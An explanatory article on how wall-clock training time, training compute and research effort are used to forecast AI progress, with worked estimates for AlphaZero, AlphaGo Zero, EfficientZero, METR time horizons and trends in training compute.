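# Wall-clock training time, compute and research effort as bases for forecasting AI progress

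## Three ways to measure what an AI result took

Wall-clock training time, training compute and research effort are three measures of what it took to produce an AI system. Wall-clock training time is the elapsed time the system spent learning. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic its computers performed during training, and research effort is the work people put into finding a learning method that works. Forecasters use these measures to predict future AI results from existing ones.

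The measures can give very different pictures of one result. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaZero, a chess program that started with only the rules of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it outperformed Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours of training. It had similar success at shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Journalists emphasized the four hours. The Week's *Google's AI became the world's best chess player in just four hours* compared the time with a viewing of an extended *Lord of the Rings* film, and Dockrill's *Google’s AI has mastered all the chess knowledge in history* compared it with the drive from New York to Washington.

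The same chess result can be described just as correctly by the computation or the research effort it took. AlphaZero's training used thousands of specialised chips at once, so it involved a very large number of operations in those four hours. The thirteen researchers behind the paper were adapting a Go program that DeepMind had introduced only two months earlier, and that program was based on a longer line of Go programs. Dockrill wrote, some way below the headline, that DeepMind had been refining the AI "for years".

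### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two phases in the life of such a network, training and inference. The developer chooses the type of network and the number of layers, and training then determines the weights. Inference is the use of the trained network. A training run is one execution of the training procedure, from the starting weights to the final ones. AlphaZero's run began with random weights and took 700,000 steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly using 4,096 board positions.

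Those positions came from self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself. At first the moves were random. After each game the program scored the result as a win, draw or loss, and the training procedure changed the weights to make good moves more likely. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes this as trial and error over millions of games.

AlphaZero chose its moves using a tree search guided by its network. A tree search looks ahead from the current position through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. A chess tree is far too large to examine whole, so the network gave a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result, which let the search concentrate on promising branches. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, ran 800 simulated continuations for each move during training. In play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess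 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

The search also supplied part of the training signal. Each training step reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game (1, 0 or −1), v is the network's prediction of that result, π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the network's own. The network therefore learns to predict who will win and to imitate the search. A move chosen after looking ahead is usually better than a first guess, so each round of play gives the network slightly better moves to imitate.

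To say when one program has become better than another, one needs a scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. The expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings and a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of AlphaZero, together with Stockfish, from games at one second per move. They then plotted the ratings against the number of training steps, and the four hours mark the point where AlphaZero overtook Stockfish. Elo ratings are purely comparative. They also tend to bunch together in high-level chess, because so many of the games end in draws.

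All of this requires a great deal of simple arithmetic, much of which can run in parallel. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip originally designed for drawing images. It performs many calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks. The core of the first generation, which Jouppi and colleagues describe, is a grid of 65,536 small units that multiply and add. Google built that generation for inference and bought GPUs for training. AlphaZero used first-generation TPUs to play its training games and second-generation ones to adjust the weights. According to Silver and colleagues, a first-generation TPU runs inference at roughly the same speed as an NVIDIA Titan V, a GPU on general sale. GPUs, TPUs and similar chips are commonly called "accelerators".

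### Hours, operations and years of work

Wall-clock time is how long a run takes from start to finish, however many machines work in parallel. A team with the same machines can use it to estimate how long a repeat would take. If a run takes four hours, the team can look at the result the same day, change something and try again, whereas a mistake in the set-up of a three-month run may set the team back three months.

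Recent headlines often give the time taken by something other than training. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) describes how the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compared the 11 days with the five-year grant that a mathematician holds for the same job. Like AlphaZero's four hours, the 11 days are wall-clock time, but they cover the work of dozens of AI agents and exclude the earlier training of the model the agents ran on.

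Training compute is the total number of operations that a run performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation. It consists of a fixed number of digits multiplied by a power of a fixed base, which lets the same format hold very large and very small values. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, extends the term's legal meaning to any "mathematical operation or assignment" that involves these numbers.

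In practice, counting operations requires a few more conventions. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, sets out its own in *Estimation*. If an older system used whole-number arithmetic, the group counts those operations instead. It counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, since chip makers usually do the same when they state a chip's speed.

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, a quantity of arithmetic. The two differ in the same way as kilometres per hour and kilometres. Many writers use "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either one. The simplest remedy is the one in the title of a LessWrong forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*. Large quantities are written with prefixes, so a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations.

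A training compute figure can be used to estimate the resources needed to repeat a training run, but not how long the run would take. If a laboratory runs the same training on half as many chips, it waits roughly twice as long but performs about the same number of operations. Some developers instead report accelerator-hours or accelerator-days, which add up the time used by all the chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, four GPUs running for five days make 20 GPU-days. This unit is closer to what a customer rents, but it depends on the chip, because 20 GPU-days now contain more operations than they did ten years ago. Epoch AI also notes that published figures usually cover the operations for the final version of a system, not the experiments that came before it.

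Research effort measures human work in researcher-years. A researcher-year is one researcher or engineer working for one year, so ten people who spend six months on a project put in five researcher-years. This measure is meant to reflect how hard the method was to find. Repeating a published result may take only a small part of the original labour, because the method is already known. Getting a comparable result on a new problem, for which nobody has a method yet, may require doing most of that kind of work again.

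Both programs in the 2017 chess match built on years of earlier work. Human experts had refined the techniques of conventional chess programs over several decades, and volunteers had been building on Stockfish since its release in 2008, according to the BBC's *Google's 'superhuman' DeepMind AI claims chess crown*. AlphaZero did without their handcrafted rules about what makes a good chess position, but it still relied on earlier research on learning. Silver and colleagues call it a more generic version of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program of October 2017, and they kept that program's training method and settings apart from the changes they list. Google's engineers had also designed the first TPU and deployed it in the company's data centres, which took 15 months according to Jouppi and colleagues. Anyone measuring the research effort behind AlphaZero has to decide how much of this earlier work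 to include, which makes effort harder to delimit than training time.

### What a forecaster wants from a past result

A forecaster may want to know when comparable results will arrive in domains that are harder to learn than chess. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the outcome. Few practical problems offer all of that. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the BBC at the time that all three games AlphaZero played were fairly "closed", and that it is much harder to cope when one does not know what is coming. A year later, Scientific American asked whether the same algorithm would succeed in games with less-defined rules. David Kramaley, who ran a chess website, was less cautious, and Dockrill quotes him as saying that the algorithm "could run cities, continents,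 universes". Silver and colleagues at DeepMind were closer to Wooldridge's view, writing in 2018 that AI systems could master specific skills but often failed when a task changed even slightly.

Forecasters can also predict who will be able to repeat a result, and how soon. It could be one rival company, a few governments, any university department or anybody with a good home computer, and the differences matter a lot for safety and regulation. Who can repeat it depends on whether the method is public, what the chips cost, who can get them and how long a group is willing to wait. A group with a tenth of the original machines may still be able to repeat the result more slowly.

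AlphaZero went from random moves to a level above the best conventional chess program in an afternoon, which raises the question of whether a more general system could improve as quickly across many fields. This question is part of the long-running dispute over "fast takeoff", a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks. A forecaster assessing that possibility would want to know how long each round of improvement takes and what has to happen between rounds, which may include buying more chips or finding a better method.

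A single measure may not serve all of these purposes. If DeepMind had repeated AlphaZero's training on twice as many chips, and the work had divided perfectly between them, the program would have passed Stockfish in two hours instead of four. The number of operations would have stayed the same, and nobody would have discovered anything about how to train a chess program. Now suppose instead that a researcher had spent a year finding a way to reach the same level with half the operations, and had then used the original chips. Training would also have taken two hours, but the number of operations would have halved and the research effort would have grown by one researcher-year.

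## Finding out which clock and which machines a headline reports

To use a figure such as "four hours", a forecaster needs to know when the clock started and stopped, which machines were running in between, and whether the figure describes training at all. Some headline figures describe the computer that played the final match. Others give the amount of in-game time a system played, or the time a person would need for the same work. A forecaster can usually find out which in a few minutes by checking the original paper.

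### When the clock started and stopped

AlphaZero's training clock started at random weights, after DeepMind's researchers had chosen the method and its settings. The four hours reported in headlines end at 300,000 training steps, where AlphaZero passed Stockfish in rating games played at one second per move. Silver and colleagues continued the run to 700,000 steps, which took nine hours in total, more than twice the headline figure. They used that later version to beat Stockfish in a 100-game match at one minute per move.

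The researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program overtaken | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Steps to overtake it | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time for all 700,000 steps | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training games in the full run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

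The rows agree with one another. Three-sevenths of nine hours is 3.9 hours, and the same calculation gives 1.9 hours for shogi and 8.0 for Go. The two chess times are still easy to mix up. For example, Buchner (2025) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* that AlphaZero needed four hours to reach superhuman play and nine to beat Stockfish.

The reported time also depends on the choice of opponent. AlphaZero's eight hours in Go is the time it took to surpass AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. By late 2017 DeepMind had two much stronger programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. A chart in Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*, puts Master more than 1,000 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, a gap at which the weaker program can expect to score less than 1%. In a footnote to the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues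 add that Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for 100 times as long, an effort they did not repeat. That is about 33 days, close to the 40 days of AlphaGo Zero's longest run. In its Go match, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days.

Some runs also stop and restart. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it trained for 180 days spread over ten months, because the team sometimes restarted the run or went back to an earlier version. A headline could accurately report either six months or ten, but the longer figure is a better guide to how long a first attempt would take, and the shorter one to an uninterrupted repeat on the same machines.

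### Training machines and playing machines

During AlphaZero's training, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the games and 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the weights. According to The Register's *Checkmate*, Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, put the training time "per TPU" at roughly two years. That is the run's total chip time, since 5,064 chips running for four hours make 20,256 chip-hours, or 2.3 years. For the full nine hours, the total is 5.2 years. Both totals are rough because they treat the two generations of TPU as equal.

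A trained program needs far less hardware to play than it needed to learn. In its matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. The published figures show how different the two jobs were:

- The four TPUs examined 80,000 chess positions per second, or 20,000 each. At that speed one chip needs 40 milliseconds for the 800 simulated continuations behind each training move, and 40 milliseconds is the thinking time that Silver and colleagues report for training.
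- A run of 44 million games in nine hours finishes about 1,360 games per second. Shared among 5,000 chips, that is one game per chip every 3.7 seconds.
- At 40 milliseconds a move, 3.7 seconds is enough for 92 moves, or 46 by each player, which is a believable length for a chess game.

The figures are consistent only if all 5,000 chips were generating training games throughout. Generating those games alone would have taken more than 15 months on the match machine's four TPUs.

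Readers of the AlphaGo Zero announcement can easily mistake the hardware the program played on for the hardware it trained on. Silver and Hassabis included a chart of the power used by successive Go programs, labeled "176 GPUs" for the earliest, "48 TPUs" for AlphaGo Lee and "4 TPUs" for both Master and AlphaGo Zero. They also state that AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Multiplying the two numbers gives 12 TPU-days of training, but the four TPUs are the machine AlphaGo Zero played on, as Silver and colleagues confirm in their account of its match with AlphaZero. The same error for AlphaZero's chess run would give 36 chip-hours instead of about 45,600, too low by a factor of more than 1,200.

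### The dispute over the Stockfish match

People can also mistake training hardware for the hardware used in play. The Register compared the 5,064 chips used to train AlphaZero with the 64 processor threads Stockfish had in the match, and concluded that the two were not on an equal footing. But the fairness of a match depends on the hardware each side plays on, and AlphaZero played on four TPUs. These still had much more computing power than the "normal PC" that Camacho Collados said Stockfish ran on. He pointed out that programs in the computer chess championship all use the same processor.

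AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a score of 64%. On the Elo scale this is a lead of about 100 points. Critics objected to more than the processors:

- DeepMind used Stockfish 8, which was no longer the latest version.
- Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.
- Each side had exactly one minute per move. In most tournaments a player has a stock of time for the whole game and decides how to spend it. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said that his team had put a lot of effort into making the program recognise critical moments and think longer about them. The fixed minute made that work useless.
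- DeepMind had not released AlphaZero's code, and all ten of the games it published from the match were AlphaZero wins.

DeepMind declined to comment while the paper was under review. Its researchers replied a year later, in the journal *Science*, with a match of 1,000 games. Stockfish now had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for positions, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, with no fixed limit on the time spent on any one move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. DeepMind also reported victories over a newer development version of Stockfish and over one with a strong library of opening moves.

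The larger match resolved the complaints about time, memory and version. It could not fully resolve the one about processors, because AlphaZero still played on TPUs and there is no agreed way to equate a TPU with an ordinary processor. The critics also seem to have been right that the original conditions favored AlphaZero, since it scored 57.5% in the larger match, a lead of about 50 Elo points, or half its earlier lead.

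None of this changes the length of the run. The four-hour figure is less certain, because it depends on how strong Stockfish was in the quick rating games, and a stronger opponent would have taken longer to overtake. "Better than the best conventional chess program after nine hours" is therefore a safer summary than "after four".

### Time inside the game

Simulated experience is the amount of play or practice a system went through, stated as the time it would take at normal speed. It can be far longer than the training run, because many copies of a game run at once and each may run faster than people play. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three days of training, or about 19 every second. Silver and Hassabis described this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021)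 assumes that a professional plays about five games a day. At that rate, 4.9 million games would take about 2,700 years, which fits Silver and Hassabis's description. At the same rate, the games in AlphaZero's 34 hours of Go training would take 11,500 years.

OpenAI gave a similar figure, about 45,000 years of Dota 2, for OpenAI Five when it beat the world champions. That is 250 years of play per day over the 180 days of actual training but only about 150 per day over the ten calendar months, so anyone quoting a daily rate has to know which period it uses.

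Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so frame counts convert directly into playing time. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) puts 200 million frames, a common training budget, at 38.5 days of play. Some programs have used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play.

In one well-known case, the play time is shorter than the training time. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, discussed the program EfficientZero in an argument about how suddenly AI progress arrives. Ye and colleagues, who built it, had reported "super-human performance" on Atari games with only two hours of play. They used the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. Each decision lasts four frames, so the program plays 400,000 frames per game, or a little under two hours. The people in the comparison had also practised for two hours.

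For each game, the three figures are:

| Play time | Actual training time | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|
| about 2 hours | 7 hours | 4 GPUs |

The training took longer than the play because EfficientZero trained on the same experience many times. It adjusted its network 120,000 times, using 256 stored positions each time. That makes about 31 million positions drawn from 100,000 decisions, so it used each decision roughly 300 times on average. It also searched old positions again with its latest network to find better moves to imitate. Ye and colleagues report that MuZero, the DeepMind program EfficientZero was based on, needed 12 hours on 64 TPUs to train one Atari agent.

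"Super-human" also needs care, because EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games. On a scale where random play counts as 0% and the human result as 100% in each game, its mean was 194% and its median 109%. A few very large wins raised the mean, such as Breakout, where it scored 414 points against the human 30. Its losses included Private Eye, where it scored 97 against almost 70,000.

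The two-hour figure measures how much data the program needs. This matters in robotics or medicine, where a system may have to learn from events that nobody can speed up. A program that needs two hours of experience is then much more practical than one that needs 925, the figure Ye and colleagues give for DQN, an earlier Atari program with a similar median score. But headline writers can easily misreport the two hours as training time, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) again describes superhuman performance "within just 2 hours of real-time gameplay".

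### Hours of human work

Since 2025 many headlines have used hours differently, to describe how difficult a task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

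To find the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

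An agent's running time can be very different from its horizon. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model could keep working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR put the model's horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes. Both figures can be right, because an agent can run for a long time on work that a person would finish quickly, or run for a long time and fail.

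METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

The current value is harder to state. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced that January take people eight hours or more. In May METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,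 2026), added much longer tasks. The best models have probably passed 16 hours by now. Extrapolating from 12 hours in February gives about 68 hours in early December if the doubling time is four months, or about 32 if it is seven.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more dependable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in human time also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to tasks that take 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

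A horizon also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary jobs. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time on METR's scale with figures from inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the estimation and some from the difference in tasks, but it is too large to treat a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work.

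### A checklist

The questions below apply to any headline that gives a time for an AI result. The answers are for AlphaGo Zero's "three days". If an answer isn't in the source, leaving it blank is safer than using a number from another row.

| Question | AlphaGo Zero's "three days" |
|---|---|
| What does the time measure? | Elapsed training time |
| When did the clock start? | At random play, with the method already chosen |
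| When did it stop? | At a version that beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Overtaking AlphaGo Master took 40 days |
| Which machines did the training? | GPUs adjusted the weights. Silver and Hassabis give no number of training chips |
| Which machines did the system play on? | One machine with 4 TPUs |
| How much simulated experience did it have? | 4.9 million games, or about 2,700 years at five games a day |

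## Converting hours into computing operations

Once a forecaster knows how long a training run lasted and which chips it used, one multiplication turns the hours into operations:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is a chip's maximum calculating speed, as stated by its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so no real run reaches 100%. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips. A headline such as "superhuman in four hours" gives only the training time, which is one of the four factors.

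### Two ways to estimate training compute

The multiplication above is the hardware method. A forecaster can instead count the operations directly, without knowing the training time or which chips were used. A network does almost the same arithmetic on every example, so the forecaster can count the operations for one example and multiply by the number of examples.

Running an example through the network to get an answer is called a forward pass. During training, a backward pass follows, which goes back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. It takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because each layer has to calculate both the change in its own weights and the error to hand to the layer before it. The total is therefore

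training compute = 3 × operations per forward pass × examples processed,

where an example counts again each time the training returns to it.

In a typical language model, the forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and the backward pass takes about four. A common estimate of training compute is therefore 6 × weights × tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI lists GPT-3's training compute as 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

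OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applies both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network that researchers at the University of Toronto built in 2012. They trained it on two GPUs for five to six days. Each GPU had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilisation of 33% the hardware method gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. For the counting method, OpenAI used 1.2 million images, 90 passes through the set, and about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and got 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, within 10% of the other estimate.

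The two methods usually agree fairly well. When Epoch AI tried both on a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, found an average difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 estimates. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when a developer has published enough detail, because the hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation.

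### AlphaZero's chess run

A first-generation TPU has 65,536 multiply-and-add units running at 700 million cycles per second, and can perform up to 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Running 5,000 of these chips for nine hours takes 45,000 accelerator-hours, in which they could perform at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations. At 30–50% utilisation, the total would be between 4.5 × 10^21 and 7.5 × 10^21.

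The count takes four steps:

- **One evaluation.** The network has about 40 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every square of the board. Each layer has 256 filters that look at 3-by-3 patches in 256 channels, so it needs 2 × 9 × 256 × 256 × 64 operations, or about 75 million. The whole network needs about 3 billion.
- **One move.** Each of the search's 800 simulations normally needs one evaluation, which makes 2.4 × 10^12 operations.
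- **All the games.** At about 92 moves each, 44 million games contain 4 billion moves. Playing them takes 9.7 × 10^21 operations.
- **The weight updates.** The run took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or 2.9 billion positions in all. At three forward passes' worth of arithmetic each, they take 2.6 × 10^19 operations.

The total is about 10^22 operations, of which the updates make up 0.3%. The first four hours of training took three-sevenths of the total, or about 4 × 10^21 operations.

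The count and the ceiling imply a utilisation of about 65%, which is high but believable, since each chip could play its own games without waiting for thousands of others. The two methods are not fully independent, because the figure of 92 moves per game comes from the number of chips and their thinking time. The games DeepMind published from the Stockfish match are longer, at roughly 80 moves by each player. If the training games had been that long, the count would be 1.7 × 10^22, more than the chips could perform at peak speed. The training games were probably shorter, and some simulations may also have reached the end of a game and needed no evaluation, which would lower the count.

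### Why published estimates differ by a factor of 200

Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about one-ninetieth of the count above, and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20. But OpenAI reported that training compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Starting from AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17, that puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10^23, more than 200 times Epoch AI's figure.

The most likely reason is that OpenAI counted self-play and Epoch AI did not. Erben and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each self-play move, but only 10^11 to train on it. The ratio is about 540 because the search evaluates the network about 1,600 times per move, while training on the result takes as much compute as three evaluations.

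These figures allow separate estimates of the two kinds of work for each run. The AlphaGo Zero rows below assume that each game had 211 moves and that the program trained on each move once. For the three-day run, they also halve Erben and colleagues' figure for compute per move, because that run's network had half as many layers.

| Run | Weight updates (FLOP) | Self-play (operations) |
|---|---|---|
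| AlphaZero, chess, 9 hours | 2.6 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^22 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours | 1.4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^22 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 5 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^22 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 6 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^23 |

Epoch AI's figure for AlphaGo Zero almost exactly matches the compute used for updates in the 40-day run, and its AlphaZero figure is close to the compute used for updates in Go. OpenAI's figure is within a factor of 2.4 of the compute used for self-play in the 40-day run, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. Counting only the compute used for updates could not have produced OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise.

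This is still an inference, because Epoch AI does not state in its table whether it counts self-play, and OpenAI's worked examples do not include AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI also lists AlphaGo Zero's training time as 20 days, which matches neither run. Averaging the two figures would be a mistake because the result would describe neither the updates nor the whole run.

The choice has a large effect on the apparent trend. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports a finding by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's figures, it used 480 times as much. The two systems came out 31 months apart, so the implied doubling time for compute is either three and a half months or more than four years.

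For most forecasting purposes, the larger figure is the right one, because a group that wanted to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training from scratch would have to generate the games as well as learn from them. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting self-play when regulators measure training compute. They reason that the games depend on the state of the network at the time, so they are part of its training and would be much less useful for training a different network.

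### The price of AlphaGo Zero's three days

In *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), Dan Huang estimated AlphaGo Zero's unpublished number of training chips from the length of the run and the number of games:

1. 4.9 million games at 211 moves each make 1.03 billion moves.
2. At 0.4 seconds per move, one machine would need 414 million seconds.
3. The run lasted 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, so about 1,595 machines must have been playing at once.
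4. With four TPUs in each machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs.
5. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, 72 hours would cost about $3 million.

For the 40-day run, Huang used 29 million games and doubled the time per move because the network had twice as many layers, which gave a cost of about $35 million. Both cost estimates are for what an outsider would have paid. Google probably paid less, since Huang notes that the rental price likely includes a healthy margin.

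The fourth step is the weakest because Huang assumed that each self-play game needed a four-TPU machine, as AlphaGo Zero's matches did. Data from AlphaZero's Go run suggests that one TPU per game was enough. In that run, 5,000 TPUs played 21 million games in 34 hours at 0.2 seconds per move. That allows 146 moves per game with one TPU per game, but only 36 with four, which is far too few for Go. If AlphaGo Zero also used one TPU per game, it needed about 1,600 TPUs, and renting them for the three-day run would have cost about $750,000.

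### From "AI and compute" to current estimates

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold per year. Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the whole period.

OpenAI attributed some of this growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the results it examined used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100. New training methods and specialised chips then made much larger runs possible, most visibly AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero.

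OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second for a day, or roughly 10^20 operations. Training AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. The first Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most language models now follow, took about 0.09, and AlphaGo Zero took well over a thousand. OpenAI listed the Transformer among several important results that needed only modest compute.

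The 3.4-month doubling time now looks too short. Using Epoch AI's compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero instead of OpenAI's reduces the increase since AlexNet from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, and lengthens the doubling time between the two systems to almost six months. This compares only two endpoints, but it shows how much the apparent growth depended on self-play, which AlexNet did not use.

Sevilla and colleagues give a different explanation, pointing out that OpenAI's trend rested on 15 systems treated as a single group. With 123 systems, they found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a group of unusually large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months. However, they had only 16 to 19 of these large models and were not confident that the models formed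 a separate group.

More recent data support a doubling time of around six months. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold per year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months, and that compute for leading models has grown 4.2-fold per year since 2018. Extending OpenAI's tenfold rate for five years therefore gives about 75 times as much compute as extending the 4.2-fold rate.

### How much of the growth came from longer runs

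Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into the factors of the hardware formula. It did this for the models that were among the ten largest by compute when they came out:

| Factor | Growth per year | Range (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

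The factors multiply, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its annual rate. Longer training accounts for ln 1.53 / (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53), or 0.43 / 1.29, which is about a third. More and faster chips account for the rest. The three rates multiply to 3.6, a little below the measured 4.2, partly because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model. Rising utilisation may also explain some of the gap. It grew by a factor of about 1.1 per year in the 22 models with data, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was so small.

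Longer training runs contribute less to compute growth outside this leading group. Epoch AI finds that training time for notable models in general has grown only 1.2-fold per year since 2010, while compute has grown 4.4-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about an eighth of the growth in compute.

Training time alone can be a poor guide to compute, even among the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, trained for 95 days and used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, trained for 90 days and used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as much.

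### What a FLOP figure leaves out

Two runs with the same number of operations may have used different levels of numerical precision. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and Erben and colleagues note that halving the bits typically doubles a chip's speed. OpenAI and Epoch AI count all operations equally, regardless of precision. This is reasonable for comparing 32-bit with 16-bit training, since Erben and colleagues report that a 32-bit model performs only marginally better for the same number of operations. But AlphaZero's 10^22 operations were mostly 8-bit, and a chip designed for 32-bit arithmetic might have taken much longer to do them.

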